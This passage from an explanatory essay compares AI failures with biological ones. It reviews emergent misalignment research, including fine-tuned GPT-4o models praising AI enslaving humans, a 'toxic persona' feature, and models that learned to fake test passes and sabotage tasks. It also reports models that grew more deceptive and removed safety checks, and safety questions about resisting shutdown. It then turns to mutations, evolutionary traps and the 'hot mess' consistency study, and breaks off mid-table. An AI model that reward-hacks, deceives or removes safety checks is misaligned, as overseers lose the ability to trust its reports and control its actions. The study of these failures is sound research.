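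The answers also read differently. When someone asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, the model sensibly suggested a polite request and then a sign. If those failed, it advised urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". This is bad advice, but it reads more like confusion than an attempt to cause harm.

When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned. This is probably because people write differently from the model, and quickly training it to write like them disrupts it. Measuring only harm would have made the models trained on the original answers look redirected toward wrong goals, when they were slightly broken.

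### A character the model already had

Why would hidden flaws in code lead to advice about robbing banks? Wang and colleagues looked for the answer inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search had three steps:

1. They compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen the most.
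2. They strengthened each of these features artificially in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave.
3. They weakened the same features in the fine-tuned models to see which made the misbehaviour go away.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation because the behaviour changed when the team changed the feature.

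According to OpenAI, a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, and that character also influences the model's answers on other subjects, such as money, marriage and ruling the world.

An example with invented numbers shows why shifting to a different character can be easier than learning one bad habit. Suppose the model is a mixture of two characters, a decent one that hides a flaw in code 1% of the time and a villain that does so 50% of the time. The villain's share starts at one in a million. If training shifts the mixture toward whichever character better predicts the examples, each flawed answer multiplies the villain's odds by 50. Four flawed answers multiply them by 6.25 million, which raises the villain's share to about 86%.

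Now suppose the user asks for flawed code to teach a class. A decent character will supply it as readily as a malicious one, so training on these examples leaves each character's share unchanged.

Real training is much less tidy than this sketch. After 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still answered the eight questions normally four times out of five. The sketch also leaves out a third character, who hides flaws in code but is otherwise decent. This character would fit the examples just as well as the villain, so the explanation works only if the model finds the villain easier to represent. Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives this some support. It found that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and fits the training data better.

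Evidence for the idea also comes from a dataset that contains no harmful advice. Betley and colleagues asked a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued 14,927 sequences of numbers, and numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. A list of numbers can't teach a model to give dangerous advice, so the training could only have brought out something that the model already associated with such numbers.

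*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts its scores on particular questions afterwards.

### Repair, and a rival explanation

If one character causes many kinds of bad answers, correcting one kind should correct the others. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers to other questions fell to 0.1%. When they trained it on 120 examples of correct health advice instead, the share fell to 0.5%.

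Researchers still disagree about how easy the repair is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a repaired model could go wrong again. OpenAI used a different model and different data, so its result may still hold, but replications should check the length of the answers.

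The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) expresses a simpler idea, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". On this view, fine-tuning weakens the good behaviour that the developers had added, and the model's earlier behaviour returns without anything new being learned. Emergent misalignment would then be a loss of capability, if we count safe behaviour as a capability.

Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because models that never had such training also become misaligned. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Betley and colleagues got a similar result with a Qwen model that had only learned to predict text. The model that had learned to comply with harmful requests is further evidence, since it lost its refusals without becoming broadly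 malicious.

Fine-tuning probably erodes some of a model's alignment even without harmful data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on two datasets of harmless but odd answers, one expressing unpopular tastes and the other containing toilet humour. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned. When a study reports a rate of only a few per cent, strange training data may account for most of it, even if the model has not learned to act like a villain.

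### When a model learns to cheat

A developer might reward something similar to writing insecure code without noticing, as with the coding models that faked passing tests, even though nobody would choose to train a commercial model on hidden security flaws. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examined this in a realistic setting. A model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more widely.

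The wider behaviour included cooperating with malicious goals and acts resembling sabotage, according to a survey of reward hacking by a different Wang and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues report that ordinary safety training reduced misalignment to zero in tests that resembled a chat, but that as much as 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Surprisingly, misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90% when the instructions during training said that this kind of cheating was acceptable. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it works by breaking a link between cheating and being a bad character generally, which the model had learned from its original training text. A decent assistant may exploit a test if someone has said that this is fine, just as it may write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it. Anthropic has begun to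 use the method when it trains Claude.

OpenAI found that misbehavior spread less widely. A relative of its o3-mini model learned to cheat on about 80% of coding tasks but scored zero on OpenAI's main misalignment test. The model did become more deceptive, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. It was also more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of another objective.

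Permission may also tie the bad behaviour to a cue instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that openly asked for them. When the same instruction appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The experiments were small and, unlike Anthropic's, used ready-made answers instead of reinforcement learning, so the results may overstate the problem in commercial training.

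### Does any of this amount to a wrong goal?

A sceptic could object that a model which misbehaves one time in five, and otherwise answers normally, seems a poor example of a machine with the wrong goal.

But the rate can be much higher than average in particular situations. When prompts resembled the coding tasks, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing, but 22.3% when it had to format its answers as Python code. Like the model that showed its science knowledge only under one label, it could pass a test that left out the relevant cue.

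The choice of questions and judge is a more serious problem. Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions, and Zhang and colleagues say the resulting misalignment varies from question to question. The judge's instructions also mention a worry that the model "might be harmful", which Gupta and colleagues think may bias the scores. When they scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of that size between two studies may therefore come only from how the answers were scored.

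The short, eight-question test can also fail to detect changes in behaviour. For insecure code, the average rate across the eight open models was 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18 on the larger test. Across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, the short test ranked the overall size of the change fairly well (a correlation of 0.84) but often failed to show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

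The rate of bad answers, however precisely measured, doesn't show whether they serve a goal. Betley and colleagues call the answers "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and see this as a difference from earlier kinds of misalignment. Their results give good reason to agree. The model fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, which would have been its best opportunities if it aimed to do harm. It also said that AI should enslave humans, and announcing such a goal is a poor way to pursue it.

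This behaviour is better described as sometimes playing a villain than as pursuing a goal of causing harm. The model keeps most of its skills and uses some of them badly, but unlike MCAS and the CoinRun agent, it doesn't steer toward one result. The sabotage in Anthropic's study comes closer to redirection, because sabotaging a task midway has a definite result and takes some skill.

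## Evolution: mutations, mistaken cues and human motives

Unlike language models and boat-racing agents, living things have no makers who can say what they wanted, so strictly speaking, evolution can't make design errors. Genes change at random, and the changes that lead to more offspring tend to spread, but nothing in the process intends any outcome. A mutation, which is a change in an organism's genes, is the closest equivalent to a machinery error. The closest equivalent to a specification error is a gap between what natural selection favoured, leaving descendants, and what the animal itself seeks.

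Genetic studies have a big advantage over the studies of software bugs, which could count only errors that had already survived some testing. Researchers can make nearly every possible small change to a gene and measure what each one does, including changes that would have killed the organism before anyone saw it.

### What a random mutation does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many mutations swap one for another. Prywes, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape*, tested 8,760 of the 8,835 possible swaps in a bacterial version of rubisco, the enzyme that plants and algae use to capture carbon dioxide. They put the altered genes into bacteria that needed working rubisco to grow on the food provided, so a worse enzyme meant slower growth. They found that 72% of the mutations were harmful, while fewer than 0.14%, or about a dozen, seemed to help,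 and only slightly. Most of the enzymes either worked almost normally or hardly worked at all.

Viruses show a similar pattern in different proportions. Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016), in *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, built influenza viruses with one mutation each. In a sample of 95 mutations spread across all the virus's genes, 31.6% were lethal, and the surviving viruses averaged 80% of normal fitness, meaning their ability to multiply in competition with the original. For dengue virus, *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* reports that 8–12% of mutations were lethal, 25–28% were clearly harmful but not lethal, and 0.5–1.5% were beneficial. That leaves about 60% with no measurable effect.

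Even the rare beneficial mutations may help only in the laboratory. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Velandia-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping mutational fitness effects across the coxsackievirus B3 proteome*, measured 42,630 mutations and found 230 beneficial ones, all in the proteins that form the virus's shell. Antibodies attack the few sites where mutations helped on average. In an infected person, the normal version of those sites probably helps the virus evade antibodies but slows its growth. A dish of cells contains no antibodies, so mutations that give up this protection can let the virus grow faster there.

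Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review many such experiments and conclude that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful, few are beneficial, and the effects depend heavily on the environment and the organism's other genes. This sounds milder than the rubisco result, partly because Prywes and colleagues kept the enzyme in short supply, so even a small loss of enzyme function slowed the bacteria down. Genes also differ in how well they tolerate mutations. Woo, Casadei and colleagues (2025), in *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS*, found that only 13% of amino-acid changes destroyed the function of the human gene BARD1.

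So a random mutation usually does little or does damage. But fitness is a single number, and it doesn't distinguish a protein that has stopped working from one that has started doing something else. If a mutation made an enzyme produce something different, the scan would record it only as harmful. Interesting changes can be hidden this way. Two of the rubisco mutations, for example, raised the enzyme's affinity for carbon dioxide, which helps when the gas is scarce, but lowered its maximum rate.

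Research on human disease comes closer to distinguishing destroyed capability from redirected capability. *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains* (Beltran, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each altered protein remained in yeast cells, because cells break down proteins that fail to fold. Of the 621 variants that cause disease or probably do, 61% made the protein less stable, compared with 40% of harmless variants.

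The other 39% cause disease although the protein seems to fold normally. Many of these mutations still only remove an ability. Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development, comes from mutations in a protein that attaches to DNA. The mutations that leave this protein stable are concentrated where it attaches. But some mutations do seem to redirect a protein. Mutations in the protein CRX cause inherited blindness. One of them makes the protein unstable and causes disease only in people who inherit two faulty copies of the gene. Two others leave the protein stable, apparently give it a harmful new activity, and cause disease even when the other copy is normal.

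That difference makes sense because a normal copy can often do the work of a broken one but can't stop a redirected copy from doing harm. Beltran and colleagues found that instability explained more of the damage in diseases that require two faulty copies than in those that require one. The 39% is therefore an upper limit on redirection, like the "wrong output" column in the bug studies. It also comes from variants that doctors had seen in patients, so it leaves out any that kill an embryo.

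### Legs in place of antennae

In fruit flies, one mutation can redirect the growth of a whole limb. The gene *Antennapedia* is normally active in the middle part of the body, where the legs grow. In one mutant, a piece of chromosome broke off and rejoined the wrong way round. According to *Homeotic Genes*, this placed *Antennapedia* beside another gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. That promoter switched *Antennapedia* on in places where it should have been off, and the flies grew a pair of legs on their heads instead of antennae.

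These are not shapeless growths. The review *Specification and Patterning of Drosophila Appendages* explains that each part of the antenna turns into the corresponding segment of a leg. Biologists regard the two as versions of the same structure, because they develop through similar programmes that differ in a few controls. *Genomic resources and toolkits for developmental study of whip spiders* summarises how the fruit fly's controls work:

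1. In a developing antenna, a gene called *homothorax* is active in much the same area as two other genes. This overlap switches on further genes that produce an antenna.
2. In a developing leg, *Antennapedia* represses *homothorax*. The three genes then act mainly in separate zones, one near the body, one in the middle and one at the tip, and the result is a leg.
3. If *Antennapedia* is active in a developing antenna, it represses *homothorax* there too, and a leg grows.
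4. The reverse also works. If *homothorax* is active throughout a developing leg, an antenna grows.

*Antennapedia* affects which programme runs, while many other genes carry out the work of building a leg. A mutation in one of those genes might deform the legs or stop them growing, whereas a mutation that changes where *Antennapedia* is active leaves the leg programme intact but makes it run in the wrong place. Similarly, one wrong name in a piece of software can call the wrong function, which then runs perfectly. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for MCAS, that an error redirects a system when it falls in one of the few parts that determine what the rest will do.

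The mutation redirects the fly's leg-building programme, which still works very well, but it degrades the fly by removing the organs it smells with. The extra legs don't serve any outcome, so nothing here resembles a goal. Embryos that inherit two copies of the mutation die early in development, so a researcher who examined only adult flies would miss these deaths.

### Beer bottles and beach lights

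Selection can also leave an animal with a behaviour that works until its surroundings change. In September 1981, male jewel beetles in Dongara, Western Australia, were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes how the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males land on discarded "stubbies", short brown beer bottles, and try to mate with them.

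They then laid four stubby beer bottles side by side on open ground. Their report, quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), says that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. They found one male holding on while ants bit into its genitals. Rentz recalls in an interview with Live Science, *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that ants dragged beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

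The beetle is a glossy golden brown. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the males responded to the colour of the bottles and to light reflecting from small bumps in the glass. A trial with four stubbies can't confirm which feature mattered, and six beetles is a small sample. But the males could clearly still fly, search, pick out an object on the ground, land on it and hold on. Damage to their eyes or wings would have made it harder to find bottles as well as females.

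Before there were bottles, "mount the big shiny brown thing" and "mount a female" would nearly always have led to the same action, just as "go right" and "get the coin" did for the CoinRun agent. Selection therefore had little chance to favor one over the other. Gwynne adds that a male's occasional mistake may not have mattered much, because sperm takes little energy to produce. Reproduction takes far more from females, and Gwynne had never heard of a female making such an error. When there are ants around the bottle, though, the mistake can kill the male. Training can also miss mistakes that do little harm.

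Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. The behaviour is intact, but a cue it relies on no longer signals what it used to. Sea turtle hatchlings fall into another one. They usually dig out of the sand at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the low horizon. On a dark beach that is the open sky over the sea, since dunes and plants block the light on the landward side. Where street lamps or hotels stand behind the beach, the brightest direction may be inland, and the hatchlings crawl toward roads and predators.

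Turtle biologists distinguish two effects of the lights on hatchlings. In misorientation, a hatchling crawls steadily in the wrong direction, while in disorientation it can't keep to any direction and wanders or circles. The same lights can therefore redirect one hatchling's navigation and defeat another's, and the tracks in the sand show which happened.

### Food, sex and contraception

Humans are the example that comes up most in arguments about AI. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger, a taste for sugar and fat, sexual desire and love of their children rather than a wish for as many descendants as possible. When food was scarce and contraception unreliable, those drives led to descendants fairly dependably. Today people buy sweets that damage their health and use contraception to have sex without conceiving.

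People still plan, cooperate and invent, so none of this came from a loss of skill. Developing the contraceptive pill, which prevents the reproduction that selection favoured, took very good chemistry. On this argument, humans show that a process that selects for one outcome can produce a highly capable creature that cares about other things.

Contraception is in one respect stronger evidence than the beetles, because it doesn't depend on a mistake. The male beetle presumably can't tell that the bottle isn't a female, but people know how sex leads to children, and many use that knowledge to avoid having any. Learning what selection favoured doesn't give them a reason to want it. A man whose goal was to have as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, yet sperm banks have to advertise for donors.

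Still, humans are an odd example of failure, because our drives have only partly stopped leading to reproduction. There are more than eight billion of us, which is a great evolutionary success for a large mammal, and many people want children for their own sake. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries, but only recently.

There is a gap between what spread genes in the past and what people now pursue, and it doesn't depend on anyone having intended anything. One objection is that evolution never had a goal for humans, so humans can't have learned the wrong one. That is a good reason not to call contraception the result of a design error, but the gap remains.

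A more damaging objection is about mechanism. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about capabilities. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly jump and whatever kept its goals acceptable fails to keep up. People who expect it often cite human history. They argue that evolution slowly built brains, which then learned much faster than evolution could add abilities, and that training might likewise build a faster learner inside an AI.

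Pope replies that the human leap had a special cause. Evolution could change only genes, which set up a brain's rewards and ways of learning. Each animal learned a great deal during its life, but almost all of it was lost when the animal died. Passing knowledge on through culture let humans keep an enormous amount of this learning. AI training changes the network directly at every step, so an AI has no comparable store of lost learning to recover. To repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to create a second learner inside the first, give it rewards that make no reference to human values, allow it vastly more learning than the outer process and leave it unsupervised.

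The same point changes how we should classify human motives. If genes supply the rewards, the training run is a person's own lifetime. Someone who grew up in a city with ice cream and contraception learned their goals there, not on the savannah, from rewards that were always for sweetness and sex and never for descendants. On that view, people are more like the boat that circled in the lagoon, which learned to score well on a flawed reward, than the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

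This seems right about the individual, and it matters for predictions about AI. Evolution could not respond quickly to the invention of the pill, whereas developers can change a reward within days if they notice the problem. It matters less for whether capability survives, because the boat and the CoinRun agent both kept their skills.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard of evidence is too strict. If we ignored every historical case whose mechanism we understand and which doesn't apply directly to AI, we would have to reject most arguments from analogy. A comment replying to the *Response* defends the standard with an invented car maker, EVO-Inc., whose situation looks like that of other car makers but has completely different causes, so we can learn nothing useful about their failures from EVO-Inc.'s.

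Others argue that less learning may have been lost during evolution than Pope supposes, because many animals pass on information without genes, for example when their young imitate them. Some also suggest that newer language models, which reason at length before they answer, again have a fast process running inside a slower one.

The rejoinder is persuasive about the speed and size of any leap in AI capabilities, since those depend on the details of the mechanism. The argument about motives requires only one case in which selection for an outcome produced skilled creatures that don't pursue it, and humans are such a case even if training works differently from evolution. But we can't infer from a single species how often this happens.

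### Creatures that evolved in a computer

Simulated evolution, unlike natural evolution, has a designer, who writes a scoring formula called a fitness function and can get it wrong. A program uses the formula to score each design in a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected cases where results surprised researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90, and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They think the most common surprise is probably that researchers selected for something other than what they intended. But a run that produced only useless creatures would not have made a good anecdote, so the collection can't show how often a mistake ruins an experiment.

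One of the best-known cases comes from the computer scientist Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Sims wanted them to find ways of moving over land, so he scored them on their average speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. If a stiff 20-metre pole topples while its foot stays put, its middle ends up 10 metres to one side. Its average speed over the ten seconds is then one metre per second, a gentle walking pace. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

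In later work, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move at all. He then scored them on the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air without jumping.

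The evolutionary algorithm worked very well in both cases, but what it produced was less impressive, since a falling pole has no skill that anyone could use for another purpose. These results belong with the reinforcement-learning agents that stood still or ended the episode early, although the somersault did require some timing.

The second case involved a bug in a simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. A hook on the plane catches a cable, and the program controls the brakes on the cable's drums. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs were braking with enormous force. In the simulator, a number too large to store rolled over to zero, so the largest forces were sometimes recorded as zero. The simulator then calculated no strain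 on the plane or the pilot and gave the program a perfect score.

After this overflow, the calculation continued with a wrong value, which went into the score, whereas the overflow in Ariane 5 caused a shutdown. The implementation error therefore had the same effect as an error in the specification, as the reversed sign did in OpenAI's GPT-2 project. The evolved programs braked as hard as possible, which takes no skill and would have wrecked any real aircraft.

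The organisms in the third case did keep a real ability. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs that copy faster if they perform certain tasks. He wanted to see how they coped with frequent mutations when none of those mutations made them faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

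Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. No organism had to plan this, because the test deleted fast mutants that copied normally in it and left those that happened to stall. Any check that removes the errors it can detect also changes which errors remain.

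Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow and passing the test, and half of its copies could still benefit in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

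## Measuring whether model errors are consistent or random

Researchers can give a language model the same task many times and check whether its mistakes are consistent. If it makes the same mistake every time, it may be heading for an outcome that its makers didn't intend, whereas a model whose mistakes keep changing probably isn't heading for anything in particular. The tracks of a turtle hatchling allow a similar check, because they show whether beach lights sent it steadily the wrong way or left it wandering in circles.

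*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether AI models fail by pursuing wrong goals or by acting inconsistently. It found that models' mistakes became less consistent the longer the models reasoned, and concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements are useful but don't establish that conclusion, because the tasks contained almost no specification errors.

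### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, naming it after American slang for a disorganised person. The theory holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume the opposite, that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, keep changing their aims and undermining their own plans.

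To test this, Sohl-Dickstein had volunteers list 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, people, and organisations such as companies and governments. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one consistent set of goals explains what each entity does. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held among living things, among organisations and among AI models.

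This survey recorded opinions, and the people who ranked coherence often disagreed. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what it does. Someone with many complicated goals can also seem to have none.

Even a real loss of coherence doesn't necessarily make an entity less effective. Suppose one entity puts 90% of its ability toward a single aim, while another has ten times the ability but puts only half of it toward its main aim. The second still applies more than five times as much ability to its main aim as the first does.

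### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on opinion, so they borrowed one from statistics. Suppose a question has a known right answer and a model answers it many times. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the model's average squared error:

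error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all of the error comes from scatter.

We can write each answer to a four-option multiple-choice question as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), while the answer B is (0, 1, 0, 0). These differ by 1 in two places, so B has a squared error of 2, as does any other wrong answer.

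- **A model that always answers B.** Its average answer is also (0, 1, 0, 0), so its bias² is 2. Its answers never vary, so its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0.
- **A model that answers A in 40% of tries and B, C and D in 20% each.** Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. It is wrong in 60% of tries at a cost of 2 each, so its total error is 1.2. The variance is the remaining 0.72, and the error-incoherence is 0.72 / 1.2, or 0.6.

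Error-incoherence can be high even when a model's rare mistakes are all the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, in 90% of tries and B in the other 10%. Its bias² is 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. With squared error and a single question, error-incoherence can never be lower than the share of tries the model gets right. If a model gave the same harmful answer to a question one time in five and the right answer otherwise, it would score 0.8, even if every harmful answer served one goal.

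Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding up the variance over many questions and dividing by the total error. A model that always answers nine questions correctly and always gives the wrong answer B to the tenth scores 0. If it instead answers B, wrongly, one time in ten on each of the ten questions and is otherwise correct, it scores 0.9. Both models are right 90% of the time, but the measure distinguishes mistakes confined to particular questions from mistakes that could occur on any question.

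Statisticians usually measure variance across several separately trained models. Hägele and colleagues instead tested one trained model repeatedly. Their measure therefore leaves out random differences between training runs, which gave some of the maze agents different preferences from others. Two agents that each consistently pursued a different wrong goal would both score 0 on this measure.

### The models and tasks

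The study used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well behind the best: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights. Hägele and colleagues gave them three kinds of task:

- **Exam questions.** GPQA has difficult science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge. For MMLU they used up to 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in total.
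- **Programming.** Agents attempted 500 repairs to real software from SWE-bench.
- **Questions about AI safety.** These asked, for example, whether the model would accept changes to its goals or want to avoid being switched off.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the exams, they used ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers with each set, so the variance reflects both the model's sensitivity to the examples and the randomness in how it picks words. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that answers could show uncertainty. The main results use a formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave the same overall pattern.

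For programming, the measure is based on which of the software's tests passed after each attempt. If a test passes in 24 of 30 attempts, its bias² is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.16, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.8. If the test never passes, the variance is 0, even if the agent wrote 30 completely different faulty programs. The measure therefore reflects the consistency of the test results rather than of the agent's behaviour. A faked pass, which is a form of reward hacking, counts as no error.

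### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

The researchers grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned on average before answering, and compared the groups. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting they tested. For programming agents, it rose with the number of actions. Among the Qwen3 models, the rise was almost the same at every size, although the larger models got more answers right.

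Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question in half by length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, because both halves contain answers to the same questions. Difficulty could otherwise have been the cause, since models reason longer about hard questions and anyone who struggles with a question will give more varied answers to it.

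The comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistent mistakes. A model might reason for longer on attempts where it happens to be unsure, which would make the length a symptom of its uncertainty. Another result supports this reading. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect a larger budget helps models go back and correct their errors.

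Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try when asked a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. A model with a strong and stable goal of staying switched on shouldn't do that. But Hägele and colleagues chose this question because it had one of the highest variances in the set, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do.

They also asked the safety questions without answer options. With no right answer to compare against, they could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning, which they did by converting each answer to a list of numbers. The variation generally grew with longer reasoning here too.

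### Larger models and averaged answers

The hot mess theory predicts that larger and more capable models will be less coherent. Hägele and colleagues found mixed evidence for this when they grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on the easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the last trend was noisy.

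On those hard questions, both kinds of error shrank as the models grew, but bias shrank faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The pattern on GPQA was similar. Error-incoherence also tended to rise with model size on the hardest MMLU questions in the Gemma 3 family, though Llama 3 was an exception. A critic of the paper pointed out that error-incoherence fell with size in four of Gemma 3's five groups of questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

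Hägele and colleagues also cite research finding that larger models increasingly make the same mistakes as each other, even when different companies built them. Shared mistakes can't be purely random, so something in the training data or the questions must be pushing the models in the same direction.

Random mistakes are easier to fix than consistent ones. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected in theory, and the bias stayed the same. In the example with four options, averaging 32 answers from the model that answers A 40% of the time would reduce its variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 60% to about 4%. The most common answer would usually be A, so choosing it would make the model right much more often than the 40% it gets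 with a single answer. Averaging would not help the model that always answers B, because its answers never vary.

Agents can't easily use this method because they usually can't return to the starting point and try 31 more times after deleting a file or sending a payment.

### A small model of goal pursuit

The most direct test of whether capability or the right aim comes first was a toy experiment by Hägele and colleagues. They wrote a simple program that always steps downhill toward the lowest point of a valley-shaped mathematical surface. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict its next step. Each trained network then had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

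Bias here is the distance from the lowest point to a network's average end point, and variance is the spread of its end points. Both fell as networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same holds for powerful AI, it would have the right aim but sometimes make mistakes in pursuing it.

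The experiment gave the networks no wrong goal to learn, though, because every path in the training data led to the same lowest point. In CoinRun, by contrast, the training levels were consistent with two goals. An experiment with valleys could reproduce this by using two low points that coincide in training and separate afterwards.

Low variance can also be misleading when a network stalls. At some point, the smallest networks could no longer follow the right path and stopped, which kept their variance down. A stalled network therefore looks more consistent than one that keeps moving, even though it has lost the ability to continue.

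### What happens when the target is wrong

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge their study's most important limit, which concerns specification error. They divide bias into the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the makers wanted. The second gap is specification error. They believe their tasks had no meaningful specification error, because exam answers and software tests were close to what anyone would want from the models.

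They expect the opposite result when the objective is poorly chosen. As a model becomes more capable, its variance shrinks, and so does the gap between its behaviour and its training objective. The specification error doesn't change, because getting better at an objective doesn't correct the objective. They worry that this error would then make up most of the total error.

Suppose three AI models of increasing size learn to keep a greenhouse at 22 degrees because training rewards them for it. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the temperature.

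| Model | Average temperature | Spread | Error-incoherence if the makers want 22 degrees | Error-incoherence if the makers want 20 degrees |
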